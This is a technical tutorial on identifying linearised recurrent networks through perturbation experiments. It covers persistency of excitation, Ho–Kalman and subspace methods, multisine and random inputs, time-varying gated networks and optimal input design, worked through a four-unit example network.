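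The lemma requires a controllable system, but it can still be used in perturbation experiments when the full network is not controllable. The perturbation response starts at zero, so in the linearised network it stays inside the controllable subspace, and the lemma applies to the dynamics within that subspace.

### Nine samples for the four-unit network

The four-unit network has the same input-output behavior as a two-state system made of h1 and h2. With n = 2, m = 1 and L = 3, the lemma requires an input that is persistently exciting of order 5, which takes at least nine samples. Two sine waves plus a constant have exactly this order. Three sine waves have order 6, but some phases may require a tenth sample.

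The impulse above, with four zeros on each side, also has nine samples and order 5. If the linearised network starts at rest, the output is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.302. The seven windows of length three are the columns of this matrix:

```
u(t)     0  0  0  0  1    0     0
u(t+1)   0  0  0  1  0    0     0
u(t+2)   0  0  1  0  0    0     0
y(t)     0  0  0  0  0    0     0.2
y(t+1)   0  0  0  0  0    0.2   0.28
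y(t+2)   0  0  0  0  0.2  0.28  0.302
```

The matrix has six rows and rank five, so exactly one linear relation holds between the rows:

y(t+2) = 1.4y(t+1) − 0.45y(t) + 0.2u(t).

This is the network's input-output equation. Its first two coefficients give the decay rates 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting the three dimensions of free input from the rank of five also gives the order of the system, which is two.

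The first two columns are zero, but the first two samples protect the experiment against an unlucky starting state. If the pulse arrives when h1 is 0.444 and h2 is −2, it brings the linearised network to rest, and no output follows. The experimenter must then use the windows recorded before the pulse to learn how the state evolves on its own. A perturbation response always starts at zero, so the experimenter can drop the first two samples and still get rank five from seven samples.

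An input with too few frequencies can produce a wrong model without any visible warning. Oveissi and Goel drove a simulated third-order system with sine waves at frequencies of 0.3 and 0.75 radians per step. The system has six unknown coefficients, and identifying them from its steady response takes three frequencies. With two, the error in the coefficients stopped shrinking before it reached zero. When they added white noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates converged. They also point out that for their estimation method the one-step prediction error tends to zero whether or not the input is rich enough, so good predictions on the recording are not evidence that the model is right.

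### Larger networks

For a network with n = 1,000 states and m = 10 input channels, trajectories of length L = 1,000 require an input that is persistently exciting of order 2,000, which takes at least 2,000 × 11 − 1 = 21,999 samples. An experimenter who doesn't know how many states are controllable can use the total number as n, because an input that is persistently exciting of a given order is also persistently exciting of every lower order. Running a network for 22,000 steps at a fixed point isn't difficult, but this count doesn't apply along a moving baseline.

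If the experimenter records the hidden state, windows of length one are enough to estimate A and B, so the required order falls to n+1 and the required number of input samples to 11,010. Finding only the controllable subspace requires order n and 10,999 samples.

In this last case the experimenter must also record the state that follows the final input. Shakouri and colleagues found that Willems and his co-authors omitted this state from their original statement of the result. Their counterexample is a system that delays its input by two steps. The input 0, 1, 0 has order 2, but if the system starts at rest, the first three states span only one dimension, and the fourth state adds the second dimension.

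The extra state also matters in the four-unit network. The network's controllable subspace has three dimensions, so an impulse with two zeros on each side is enough. The hidden state is zero until the pulse arrives and then takes the values B, AB and A²B. A²B comes after the fifth and final input, and without it the recorded states would span only two dimensions.

### Is the condition necessary?

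The lemma shows that order n+L is sufficient, not that it is necessary, though engineers have often treated it as a requirement. Shakouri and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which they apply the input 1, 0, 0 to the two-step delay and take L = 1. Whatever the starting state, the three recorded pairs of input and output span the whole plane, which is the set of all trajectories of length one. Meeting the lemma's condition would have taken order 3 and five samples. The example refutes necessity only for this system, and it is modest because learning that any pair of input and output can occur reveals nothing about the dynamics.

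Their main theorem shows that order n+L is still necessary in another sense. They call an input universal if it works for every controllable system with n states, from every starting state, and they prove that every universal input has order n+L. To prove this, they take an input that lacks this order, so that some linear relation holds among every n+L consecutive samples. From the coefficients of this relation they construct a controllable system and a starting state for which one combination of the state variables always equals a fixed combination of the next L inputs. If the output is that combination of state variables, the recording contains no window in which the output moves while the input stays at zero, although the system can produce one.

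In one numerical example, a system with three states and two inputs is given eight random-looking input samples. For windows of length one, the input would have to be persistently exciting of order 4, which requires at least eleven samples. With only eight, the construction produces a system whose recorded states and inputs span fewer than the required five dimensions.

For systems with one input, Shakouri and colleagues show that almost every controllable system has a starting state that leads to such a failure if the input is not persistently exciting enough. Their result does not establish how many of these states there are. Yang and Lee show that they almost never occur in systems with one input and one output.

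The input can be modeled as the output of a small linear system with no input of its own, called a signal generator. For a long enough recording, the order of excitation equals the generator's dimension, which is one for a constant and two for a sine wave. If the generator shares no eigenvalue with the driven system's state matrix A, the system's response splits into a steady response that follows the generator and a transient that decays at the system's own rates. The steady response supplies as many dimensions as the generator has, up to a limit, and the transient can supply n more, where n is the number of states in the driven system. The fundamental lemma has to hold even without a transient, so it requires an input with a higher order of excitation.

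An experimenter needs L = n+1 to recover the system's input-output equation. The fundamental lemma then requires a generator of dimension 2n+1 and 4n+1 samples. Yang and Lee's theorem requires only dimension n+1 and 3n+1 samples for almost all systems and starting states. For a system with 1,000 states, this reduces the input from 1,000 sine waves plus a constant to 500 plus a constant, and the number of samples from 4,001 to 3,001. For the two-state part of the four-unit network, with L = 3, their theorem gives the following.

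| Signal | Order | Enough samples | Does it recover all trajectories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sine wave | 2 | none | never |
| one sine wave plus a constant | 3 | 7 | from almost every starting state |
| two sine waves | 4 | 8 | from almost every starting state |
| two sine waves plus a constant | 5 | 9 | from every starting state |

The input 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 is a constant plus a cosine with a period of four steps. Starting from rest, the linearised network outputs 0, 0, 0.4, 0.76, 0.884, 1.096, 1.536. The five windows of length three, taking input and output together, have rank five, so this input, which is persistently exciting of order 3, is enough to recover the full input-output equation.

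It fails if the network starts at h1 = 3.951 and h2 = 1.6. That state already belongs to the steady response, so there is no transient, and the recording repeats itself every four steps. The rank is then only three. An experimenter who subtracts the three dimensions of free input would conclude that the network has no internal state at all. (These values are far outside the range of a tanh unit, but dividing the state and the input by 1,000 gives the same failure at a realistic size.)

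The lower-order signals rely on the transient, so the experimenter has to start recording as soon as the perturbation begins. In many experiments on physical systems, engineers discard the transient, so they need higher-order signals. The experimenter can restart a trained network from the same state repeatedly, so the transient is available in every run. If it decays quickly, however, it appears in only a few samples, and rounding may hide the directions it is supposed to supply.

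### Choosing each input after seeing the last output

Choosing each input based on the outputs so far can reduce the number of samples needed below what persistency of excitation requires. Shakouri and colleagues credit van Waarde (2021) with first showing this. Camlibel, van Waarde and Rapisarda (2025) later constructed the shortest possible experiments for identifying a linear system.

The saving comes from choosing inputs so that every new window adds a dimension. The windows have to span n + Lm dimensions, so at least that many windows are needed, which takes n + L(m+1) − 1 samples. With one input channel, as long as the windows do not yet span the whole space, at most one value of the next input fails to add a dimension, so the experimenter only has to avoid that value at each step. If several values failed, every relation satisfied by the windows so far would leave out the latest input.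 Shifting such a relation by one step, as in the proof of the lemma, would then show that all its coefficients are zero, which would mean that the windows already span the whole space.

For the network with 1,000 states and ten inputs, this reduces the number of samples from 21,999 to 11,999. For one input, one output and L = n+1, it gives 3n+1 samples, the same number as Yang and Lee's fixed signals. These are the minimum lengths for a single recording, because a shorter one doesn't contain enough windows.

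Random inputs are attractive for the same reason. A number drawn at random from a continuous range avoids a single forbidden value with probability one, even if the experimenter never looks at the output. For any given controllable network and starting state, 11,999 steps of random input are therefore enough in exact arithmetic. The other 10,000 samples guarantee that one fixed signal works for every such network and every starting state. An experimenter who studies one network and can repeat a failed run has little need for that guarantee.

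One can also judge the data instead of the input. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) call data informative for a property if every system that could have produced the data has that property. They note that some questions require less than a full model. For instance, finding a controller that stabilises a system takes less information than finding the best one. In a perturbation experiment on hidden states, the rank of the recorded responses shows directly whether they span as many dimensions as expected.

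### Process noise

In noisy systems, subspace identification can fail even with a very rich input. Subspace methods split a recording into past and future. They use the last few inputs and outputs to estimate the current state, then relate this estimate to the next few outputs after accounting for the next few inputs. Knudsen writes that Van Overschee and De Moor, as well as Verhaegen, had claimed that the estimated observability matrix converges to the correct one, up to a change of basis, if the input is persistently exciting and the number of past samples is at least n.

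Subspace estimates can be inconsistent even when the input is persistently exciting of any order. Jansson and Wahlberg (1998), in *On consistency of subspace methods for system identification*, show this with a two-state system that has both poles (decay rates) at 0.9184 and process noise disturbing its state. The system mainly passes low frequencies, but the input consists mainly of high ones. When the method uses two past samples, the estimates never converge to the correct values.

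Knudsen repeated the example with a million samples. With two past samples, the largest relative error in the coefficients of the input-output part was 3.62, and with three it was 0.027. He attributes the failure to a loss of rank. The past samples don't determine the state completely, and the part they miss can cancel one direction of the estimated state. Using more past samples shrinks the missing part, and a large enough number always restores convergence. Knudsen doesn't say how many are enough in general, but he cites a thesis in which Chui (1997) obtained 3n under an additional assumption. He also calls the example a worst case, since no engineer would choose that input for such a system.

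Chiuso and Picci (2004), in *On the ill-conditioning of subspace identification with inputs*, attribute the ill-conditioning to inputs that are correlated over time. Past inputs shaped the current state, so future inputs that are correlated with them carry information about that state. Once the method has accounted for the future inputs, the remaining variation in the state may no longer cover every dimension.

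A deterministic recurrent network has no process noise, since the same starting state and inputs always produce the same run. Jansson and Wahlberg also showed that without noise, a persistency of excitation condition on the input is enough for convergence, so their counterexample doesn't apply to experiments on such a network. The error from curvature repeats exactly in every run, so it isn't process noise, and averaging over repetitions doesn't remove it.

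Some trained networks do have random disturbances in the state. These include networks with noise added to their hidden units, those that keep dropout (the random silencing of units) switched on, and language models that sample a token and feed it back as the next input. If the experimenter can fix the random seed, the baseline and perturbed runs receive the same noise, and subtracting one run from the other cancels additive noise in the hidden units to first order. Dropout does not cancel, because it changes A from step to step, and a sampled token may differ between the two runs even with the same seed. If the seed can't be fixed, the noise stays in the perturbation response, and it's prudent to use many more past samples than the expected number of states.

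## Impulses, random sequences and multisines: construction and analysis

An impulse, a random sequence and a multisine can all identify the same linearised network, but each requires a different experiment and calculation. Most of these calculations assume constant A, B and C, so the baseline run stays at a fixed point in all but the last part of this section, which covers moving baselines.

### Impulses and the Ho–Kalman algorithm

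Within the linear range, dividing the output response to a pulse in one input channel by the pulse's size gives that channel's Markov parameters. Each channel needs its own run.

If the experimenter records the hidden state, the responses B, AB, A²B, … span the controllable subspace. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into orthogonal directions and gives the strength of each, then supplies a basis. If only the output is available, the usual tool is Ho and Kalman's 1966 algorithm, which factorises the Hankel matrix of the Markov parameters into an observability matrix and a controllability matrix. Any factorisation of the right rank works, because input-output data do not determine the basis of the state space.

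*Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) sets out the steps, shown here for the four-unit network, whose first four Markov parameters are 0, 0.2, 0.28 and 0.302.

1. Form the Hankel matrix with rows (0, 0.2, 0.28) and (0.2, 0.28, 0.302).
2. Drop its last column to get H⁻, with rows (0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.28). Drop its first column instead to get H⁺, with rows (0.2, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.302). H⁺ is H⁻ one step later.
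3. Compute the singular value decomposition H⁻ = UΣVᵀ and keep the n largest singular values. Here they are 0.384 and 0.104, and both stay.
4. Split the result into O = UΣ^½ and Q = Σ^½Vᵀ, which serve as the observability and controllability matrices.
5. Read C from the first row of O, which is (0.286, 0.286), and B from the first column of Q, which is (0.286, −0.286).
6. Since H⁺ = OAQ, recover A by multiplying H⁺ by the inverse of O on the left and the inverse of Q on the right. For matrices that aren't square, use pseudo-inverses.

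The last step gives

```
A = | 1.327  -0.594 |
    | 0.594   0.073 |
```

whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. CB is zero and CAB is 0.2, as they should be. None of the entries resembles the original weights, because the two estimated states are mixtures of h1 and h2.

The same algorithm can also locate the subspaces among the hidden units. If the experimenter treats every recorded unit as an output, the estimated C has one row per unit, and its columns span the controllable subspace. If the experimenter instead injects a pulse into each hidden unit in turn and records only the real output, the estimated B has one column per unit, and its rows span the observable subspace.

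A 2×2 matrix is the smallest that works here, but a larger one is safer. With a 10×10 H⁻, which takes 20 Markov parameters, the second singular value rises from 0.104 to 0.357. Oymak and Ozay prove that the estimates of A, B and C stay close to correct as long as the error in the Hankel matrix is small compared with the system's smallest nonzero singular value. For a given error in the Markov parameters, their bound on the Hankel error grows with the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension. Going from two rows to ten therefore raises the bound by a factor of 2.2 and the singular value by a factor of 3.4. The algorithm does not require A to be stable, but the user must choose n, which is easy when the singular values drop sharply and a matter of judgement when they fall gradually.

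### Random sequences and least squares

For a random sequence, the experimenter draws each input from a Gaussian distribution or tosses a coin between +a and −a. Each output then combines the responses to many earlier inputs:

δy(t) = CB δu(t−1) + CAB δu(t−2) + CA²B δu(t−3) + …

Suppose the input to the linearised four-unit network begins +1, +1, −1. The outputs at steps 2, 3 and 4 are 0.2, 0.48 and 0.382. The first output is CAB. Subtracting the second input's contribution from the second output gives CA²B = 0.48 − 0.2 = 0.28. Subtracting the contributions of the second and third inputs from the third output gives CA³B = 0.382 − 0.28 + 0.2 = 0.302.

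Solving for one parameter at a time carries any error into later ones, so it is better to collect many more equations than unknowns and solve them by least squares. Oymak and Ozay analyse this for a single run with Gaussian input. They estimate only the first T Markov parameters and treat the remaining effect of older inputs as noise. A larger T leaves out less of the response but adds unknowns. With m input channels, each output has Tm unknowns, and the error scales roughly as √(Tm/N), where N is the number of equations.

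The method was tested on five-state systems with three inputs and two outputs, using T = 6, 12 and 18. Without noise, T = 18 gave the smallest error because it left out the least of the input history. With noise, the three performed about equally, though T = 6 needed the fewest samples to become accurate. An experimenter who can restart the network avoids this trade-off between error and sample count, because a run of at most T steps from an unperturbed state has no older inputs to leave out, and many short runs can supply the equations.

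Once the Markov parameters are known, the Ho–Kalman algorithm turns them into A, B and C as before. In exact arithmetic, random inputs save no computation over impulses if the goal is the full set of Markov parameters. For 512 input channels and 50 Markov parameters each, impulses take 512 runs of 50 steps, or 25,600 steps in all, and a random sequence needs at least 25,600 equations. But random inputs spread the disturbance over many steps, which allows much more total energy at the same peak amplitude.

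### Removing the effect of future inputs

Markov parameters are an inefficient way to describe a network with long memory. A mode with decay rate 0.99 still has a tenth of its initial amplitude after 229 steps, so T would have to be in the hundreds even if the network had only one state. N4SID (numerical algorithms for subspace state space system identification) and MOESP (multivariable output-error state space) avoid this by estimating the observability matrix directly from the recording.

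For a window of three steps, the linearised network obeys

(δy(t), δy(t+1), δy(t+2)) = Γ δh(t) + H (δu(t), δu(t+1), δu(t+2)).

Γ stacks C, CA and CA². H, a lower-triangular matrix of Markov parameters, adds the effect of inputs inside the window. We want the column space of Γ, but the inputs obscure it.

Subtracting the outputs of two windows that have the same inputs removes the inputs' effect. If the input to the four-unit network is +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, the windows starting at steps 0 and 3 have identical inputs. Their outputs are (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.48, 0.382, 0.519). Subtracting the first from the second cancels the H term and leaves (0.48, 0.382, 0.319), which is Γ times the difference between the two starting states. The network would produce this output if it started from that difference and received no input, and the output satisfies 0.319 = 1.4 × 0.382 − 0.45 × 0.48. A second,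 linearly independent difference would complete a basis for the column space of Γ, which is a plane for a two-state system.

Long recordings seldom contain exact repeats, so the methods use weighted sums of windows in which the inputs cancel. Put the inputs of all windows into the columns of a matrix U_f and the outputs into Y_f, where f stands for "future". The projection

Π = I − U_fᵀ(U_f U_fᵀ)⁻¹U_f

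satisfies U_fΠ = 0. Multiplying the equation for all windows by Π on the right therefore leaves Y_fΠ = ΓX_fΠ, where X_f holds the starting states. If the input is rich enough, the rank of Y_fΠ is the order of the system and its columns span the same space as those of Γ.

Without noise, the method could stop there. Noise in the outputs survives the projection, however, and fills the remaining dimensions. To suppress it, N4SID uses the steps before each window, since earlier inputs and outputs carry information about the starting state but not about later measurement noise:

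1. Choose a window length i larger than the expected order, and cut the recording into overlapping stretches of 2i steps.
2. From each stretch, put the first i inputs and outputs into a column of W_p (the "past"), and the last i inputs and outputs into columns of U_f and Y_f.
3. Fit Y_f by least squares as L_pW_p + L_uU_f.
4. Discard L_uU_f and keep L_pW_p. This is the oblique projection of the future outputs onto the past, along the future inputs.
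5. Take its singular value decomposition. The number of singular values clearly above the noise is the order, and the corresponding left singular vectors, scaled, give Γ.
6. Read C from the first block of Γ. Find A from the fact that Γ without its last block, times A, equals Γ without its first block. Then find B by least squares.

*A Unifying Theorem for Three Subspace System Identification Algorithms* (Van Overschee and De Moor, 1995) proves that N4SID, MOESP and canonical variate analysis all start from this oblique projection and differ only in how they weight it before the singular value decomposition. N4SID applies no weights, while MOESP multiplies by Π once more so that it ranks directions by the part of the past that the future inputs cannot explain. For an exactly linear system with unlimited data, all three find the same order and subspace. The weights matter when the experimenter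 keeps fewer directions than the system has, or when curvature makes every singular value nonzero.

In their book, Van Overschee and De Moor compare the simple projection with the oblique one on a simulated one-state system. Both recovered A without bias when the output noise was white, but only the oblique projection did when the noise was correlated over time. This difference matters for a network with noisy outputs, but the simple projection is sufficient for a deterministic one. If the oblique projection is used on noise-free data, its least-squares step needs a pseudo-inverse, because the earlier inputs and the starting state determine the earlier outputs, which makes the rows of W_p linearly dependent.

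If the only nonzero input is an impulse just before the future window begins, the successive starting states are B, AB, A²B and so on. The oblique projection then becomes the Hankel matrix of the Markov parameters, and the calculation reduces to Ho and Kalman's.

None of this is necessary if the experimenter can record the whole hidden state, because an ordinary regression of δh(t+1) on δh(t) and δu(t) then gives A and B in the original coordinates. But the regression can determine A only along directions in which the perturbation moves the hidden state. In the four-unit network, h4 never moves, so standard least-squares software, which returns the minimum-norm solution, sets the h4 column of A to zero. The true column contains 0.1 and 0.7. A zero in an estimated A may therefore reflect only a lack of data.

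### Multisines

A multisine of period N is the sum

u(t) = Σₖ Aₖ sin(2πkt/N + φₖ),

where k runs over the chosen frequencies, at most N/2. The experimenter picks the amplitudes Aₖ, usually all equal, and the phases φₖ. Decuyper, Tiels and Schoukens (2021), in *PNLSS Toolbox 1.0*, describe software that draws each phase at random between 0 and 2π. Their example has a period of 1,024 samples, a root-mean-square value of 0.05, and equal amplitudes up to 90% of the highest possible frequency. It uses four sets of random phases and three periods of each. It also leaves out the even values of k so that the response there can reveal nonlinearity.

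The analysis relies on the steady response, in which a stable linear system repeats with the same period as its input, so the experimenter first has to let the transient die out. The slowest mode in the four-unit network's input-output behaviour shrinks to 0.12% of its initial size in 64 steps. A mode multiplied by 0.99 at each step would take nearly 690 steps to reach 0.1%. Joining several multisines into one run creates a new transient at every join, so Decuyper and colleagues add an extra period before each segment and discard it.

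After the transient, the experimenter takes the Fourier coefficients of input and output over a whole number of periods. For a single input, dividing output by input at each chosen frequency ω gives the frequency response

G(ω) = C(e^{iω}I − A)⁻¹B.

Whole periods are essential because sine waves at different multiples of 2π/N are orthogonal only over a full period. Over a partial period, each sine wave leaks into the coefficients of the others. In a deterministic network, every steady-state period is identical, so one period is enough. In physical experiments, engineers record several periods to average out noise.

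The input cos(πt/4) + cos(πt/2) − cos(3πt/4) repeats every eight steps. At its three frequencies, the steady output of the linearised four-unit network is 0.370, 0.133 and 0.081 times as large as the input. These three ratios and the corresponding phase shifts determine the two-state system.

Any transient still present adds an error. *Finite Sample Frequency Domain Identification* (Tsiamis, Abdalmoaty and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound in which this error falls as 1/N, where N is now the length of the recording, while the error from noise falls only as 1/√N. In a long noisy recording, the transient therefore adds less error than the noise does. In a noise-free network, the only other errors come from curvature and rounding.

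To get from the frequency response to a subspace, note that moving one step forward multiplies a steady wave of frequency ω by z = e^{iω}. If X, U and Y are the Fourier coefficients of state, input and output, then zX = AX + BU and Y = CX. Stacking Y, zY and z²Y therefore gives

(Y, zY, z²Y) = ΓX + H(U, zU, z²U),

with the same Γ and H as for windows in time. Each frequency takes the place of a window, and its real and imaginary parts supply two columns. The rest follows the earlier route. You, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Combined Invariant Subspace & Frequency-Domain Subspace Method*, remove the inputs by a QR decomposition (a numerically stable way to carry out the projection), choose the order from the singular values, and read C and A from Γ. They then find B by fitting the frequency response. Their method needs a stable A, a known period and an upper limit on the order, and they suggest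 dropping the first few periods to reduce the influence of the transient.

Recording the hidden states again makes the task easier, because the real and imaginary parts of X lie in the controllable subspace. When the input is a constant plus a cosine of period four, the steady states of the four-unit network give the vectors (4, 2, 5, 0), (−0.049, −0.4, −0.488, 0) and (0.124, −0.8, −0.610, 0). These vectors are linearly independent and span the controllable subspace.

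An experimenter can analyze the response to a multisine with N4SID instead of Fourier analysis. N4SID can use the whole recording, including the initial transient, and is often the better choice for a network.

### Crest factor

The crest factor of a signal is its peak divided by its root-mean-square value. It matters because the peak determines whether the network stays in its linear range, while the root-mean-square value affects how far the response rises above noise or rounding error.

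A single impulse in T steps has a root-mean-square value of 1/√T times its peak, so its crest factor, the ratio of peak to root-mean-square value, is √T. A binary sequence is always at its peak magnitude, so its crest factor is 1. A Gaussian sequence has no fixed maximum, so its crest factor grows slowly with length. For 1,024 samples, the median peak magnitude is about 3.4 standard deviations. A random-phase multisine with many frequencies behaves similarly, because the sum of many independent waves is nearly Gaussian.

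| Signal over 1,024 steps | Crest factor |
|---|---|
| one impulse | 32 |
| Gaussian sequence | about 3.4 |
| multisine, many frequencies, random phases | about 3 to 3.5 |
| sine wave | 1.41 |
| binary sequence | 1 |

Changing the phases of a multisine can lower its crest factor without changing its frequencies or energy. The sum cos(πt/4) + cos(πt/2) + cos(3πt/4) has a crest factor of 2.45 because all three waves peak together at t = 0, where the sum reaches 3. Reversing the sign of the third wave lowers the crest factor to 1.15 and gives the signal used above, whose eight values are 1, 1.41, −1, −1.41, 1, −1.41, −1 and 1.41. With more frequencies, a simple approach is to draw many sets of random phases and keep the set with the lowest peak.

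An input with a low crest factor can still produce a hidden-state response with a high one. A binary sequence may by chance contain a long run of +1s, which acts like a step and can saturate a slow unit such as h3. If the experimenter can record the hidden state, its peak response is therefore worth checking too.

### Several inputs together

Disturbing one channel at a time is the simplest way to separate the channels' effects, but it takes one run per channel. With independent random sequences on all channels, a single long run can be enough, because the least-squares equations include a separate set of unknowns for each channel. Oymak and Ozay tested their three-input systems this way. The sequences must be independent because sending the same one to two channels reveals only the sum of their effects.

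Periodic signals can also separate channels. Tsiamis and colleagues use as many experiments as there are inputs and arrange the Fourier coefficients at each frequency in a matrix, with one row per channel and one column per experiment. They can separate the channels if this matrix is invertible. Exciting one channel at a time makes the matrix diagonal, but it can also be a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which lets every channel be active in every run. For two channels, the experimenter sends u to both in the first run, then u to the first channel and −u to the second in the second run. Half the sum of the two responses is the response to the first channel's input, and half the difference is the response to the second's. For m channels, shifting the phase of channel j in run r by 2πjr/m at every frequency has the same effect.

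Separate frequency grids require only one run. For example, one channel might receive the frequencies k = 1, 3, 5, … and the other k = 2, 4, 6, …, so that each frequency in the response belongs to one channel. This either coarsens the frequency resolution for each channel or requires a longer period. Giving 512 channels four frequencies each takes 2,048 frequencies and a period of more than 4,096 steps.

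Curvature is also a bigger problem in this design. A tanh unit driven at one frequency produces a weaker response at three times that frequency, and the analysis would attribute that response to whichever channel is assigned the higher frequency. Orthogonal phases don't mix frequencies between channels in this way, but m simultaneous signals push the network further from its baseline than a single signal does.

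### When A changes from step to step

Periodic methods fail when the linearisation changes during the run. This is the normal situation in gated networks such as LSTMs, which multiply parts of the hidden state by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input and its previous state. It is also normal in selective state-space models such as Mamba, where the update has the form

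h(t+1) = A(u(t))h(t) + B(u(t))u(t).

When the inputs are fixed, a perturbation of any size to the hidden state h propagates exactly linearly through such a layer. A perturbation to the input also changes the matrix that multiplies h, so its effect depends on the value of h at that time.

A single unit shows how a fixed-A analysis goes wrong. Suppose its perturbation follows δh(t+1) = a(t)δh(t) + δu(t), where a gate sets a(t) to 0.9 at even steps and 0.1 at odd ones. A pulse at an even step produces the response 1, 0.1, 0.09, 0.009, …. The ordinary Hankel matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.09) has rank two, so the Ho–Kalman algorithm returns two states with eigenvalues 0.3 and −0.3, although the network has only one state and neither eigenvalue corresponds to anything in it.

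The remedy is to keep track of when each pulse arrives. Let g(t, s) be the output at step t after a unit pulse at step s. These generalised Markov parameters satisfy

δy(t) = Σ g(t, s)δu(s), summed over all s before t.

Applying an impulse at a different step in each run measures the impulse responses g(t, s) directly. Random perturbations can also measure them if every run repeats the same baseline. *Stochastic Feedback Control of Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2017) runs many simulations along one nominal trajectory, disturbs the inputs differently in each, and subtracts the undisturbed outputs. *A Decoupled Data Based Approach to Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2018) then solves for g(t, s) by least squares across the runs.

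For a baseline of 1,000 steps and ten input channels, the impulse and random designs both need 10,000 runs to cover every pair of steps. If responses die out within 50 steps, 500 runs are enough, because the random design has only 50 earlier inputs per channel to separate at each step, and an impulse run can contain a pulse every 50 steps.

The experimenter next builds a separate Hankel matrix for each step t. Its rows correspond to the outputs at t, t+1 and so on, and its columns to the pulses at t−1, t−2 and so on. The matrix is the product of two others, one describing how the state at step t affects later outputs and the other describing which states earlier inputs can produce at step t. Its rank is the number of state directions at step t that earlier inputs can produce and that also affect later outputs. In the gated unit, the matrix at an even step has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.09),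 and its rank is correctly one.

*A Separation-based Approach to Data-based Control for Large-Scale Partially Observed Systems* (2017) obtains A(t), B(t) and C(t) from the singular value decompositions of the Hankel matrices at t and t+1. Engineers call this the time-varying eigensystem realisation algorithm. Its basic form keeps the number of states fixed, which may not suit a network whose gates open and close.

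The beginning and end of a run need extra data, because too few pulses come before the first steps and too few outputs follow the last steps. *An Information-State Based Approach to Linear Time Varying System Identification and Control* (2022) notes that a related method therefore needs a second experiment, which starts the system from random nonzero states and applies no input. *The impact of modeling approaches on controlling safety-critical, highly perturbed systems* (2025) lists the same two kinds of data for the time-varying realisation algorithm. In a network, random starting displacements also excite directions that no input can reach, such as h4. The experimenter can avoid this by starting the disturbance some steps before the stretch of interest and continuing to record after it.

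If the hidden state is not recorded, the matrices estimated at each step are in their own arbitrary basis, so the eigenvalues of an estimated A(t) have no meaning by themselves. If it is recorded, the experimenter can regress δh(t+1) on δh(t) and δu(t) across runs at each step, which gives A(t) and B(t) in the coordinates of the hidden units. For a network with 1,000 units and ten inputs, determining both matrices fully takes at least 1,010 runs and requires perturbing the hidden state as well as the inputs. If input perturbations move the hidden state in only 50 directions, 60 runs are enough to find how A(t) acts on those directions.

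If the baseline repeats every few steps, the experimenter can return to fixed matrices by treating each full cycle as one long step. For the gated unit, each two-step cycle multiplies a perturbation by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. *Cyclic Reformulation Based System Identification for Periodically Time-varying Systems* (2024) identifies such a system from rearranged inputs and outputs, then recovers the matrices for each step of the cycle.

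The other option is to hold the input constant until the network settles at a fixed point, where the gates stop changing. But the resulting A is specific to that input, and a gated network may never come near the fixed point while processing a real sequence.

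## Which signal gives the smallest error under an energy or a peak limit

Two signals can both be rich enough to identify a network and still give estimates of very different accuracy when the recorded outputs are noisy. Which signal gives the smaller error depends on whether the experimenter has to limit the signal's energy, its peak or the size of the hidden state.

### The covariance of the estimate

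Suppose an experimenter perturbs a network with one input and one output around a fixed point and wants its first r Markov parameters, stacked in a vector g. Each recorded output response is a weighted sum of earlier inputs plus noise, so all the outputs together satisfy

Y = Zg + ξ.

Each row of Z holds the r inputs that precede one output, latest first. Each column is therefore a copy of the input, delayed by one step more than the column before it. The vector ξ holds independent noise of variance σ². Least squares gives the estimate ĝ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀY, and substituting for Y leaves the error ĝ − g = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀξ. This error averages to zero, and its covariance is

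(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ(σ²I)Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ = σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹.

The unknown g does not appear in this formula, so the experimenter can compute the error bars before running the experiment. The diagonal entries of ZᵀZ are the energies of the delayed copies, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much the copies overlap. A good input makes the diagonal entries large and the off-diagonal entries small.

Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate CB and CAB from two runs of two steps each. If the input in both runs is the impulse (1, 0), then ZᵀZ = 2I and both estimates have variance σ²/2. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the overlaps in the two runs cancel, ZᵀZ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, and the variances are σ²/4 for CB and σ²/2 for CAB. At equal peak, the sign sequences therefore halve the variance for CB and leave the variance for CAB unchanged.

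But each sign sequence has twice the energy of an impulse. Dividing both sequences by √2 to equalise the energy doubles the variances to σ²/2 and σ², which is worse than with the impulses. This is because the recording ends before the input at the second step has its effect through CAB.

### The theorems of Tu and colleagues

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification* (Tu, Boczar and colleagues, 2017) works out this comparison for any r. The system is linear and stable, with one input and one output. The experimenter makes m independent runs of T = 2r steps, with output noise of variance σ², and estimates the first r coefficients of the impulse response by least squares. The error is the largest difference between the true and estimated frequency responses over all frequencies, and the aim is to keep it below ε with high probability.

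Part of this error comes from truncating the response after r coefficients, so r has to be large enough to keep that part below ε/2. In the four-unit network, whose frequency response has a maximum of 4, the truncation error is below 0.01 with 59 coefficients.

First suppose that each run's input has total energy at most 1. Each diagonal entry of ZᵀZ is then at most m. The trace of the inverse of a positive definite matrix is at least the sum of the reciprocals of its diagonal entries, so the r variances add up to at least σ²r/m. Sending an impulse in every run makes ZᵀZ equal to mI and reaches this bound, so impulses minimize the sum of the variances, a criterion statisticians call A-optimality.

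Suppose that the input may not exceed 1 at any step. A run can then have an energy of up to 2r. Tu and colleagues use the inputs cos(2πit/n) and sin(2πit/n) for i = 0, …, n−1, one per run, with n at least T. The overlaps cancel when summed over all the runs, and the diagonal entries of ZᵀZ are mT/2, m(T−1)/2 and so on. The r variances add up to about 1.4σ²/m, which is within a factor of two of the minimum. The factor of two arises because the square of a sine wave averages one half. Sequences of +1 and −1 avoid this loss, and Tu and colleagues construct an exactly optimal set when r and T are powers of two, T is larger than r, and m is a multiple of T.

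| | Energy of each run at most 1 | Peak at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | impulses | sines and cosines |
| Sum of the r variances | σ²r/m | about 1.4σ²/m |
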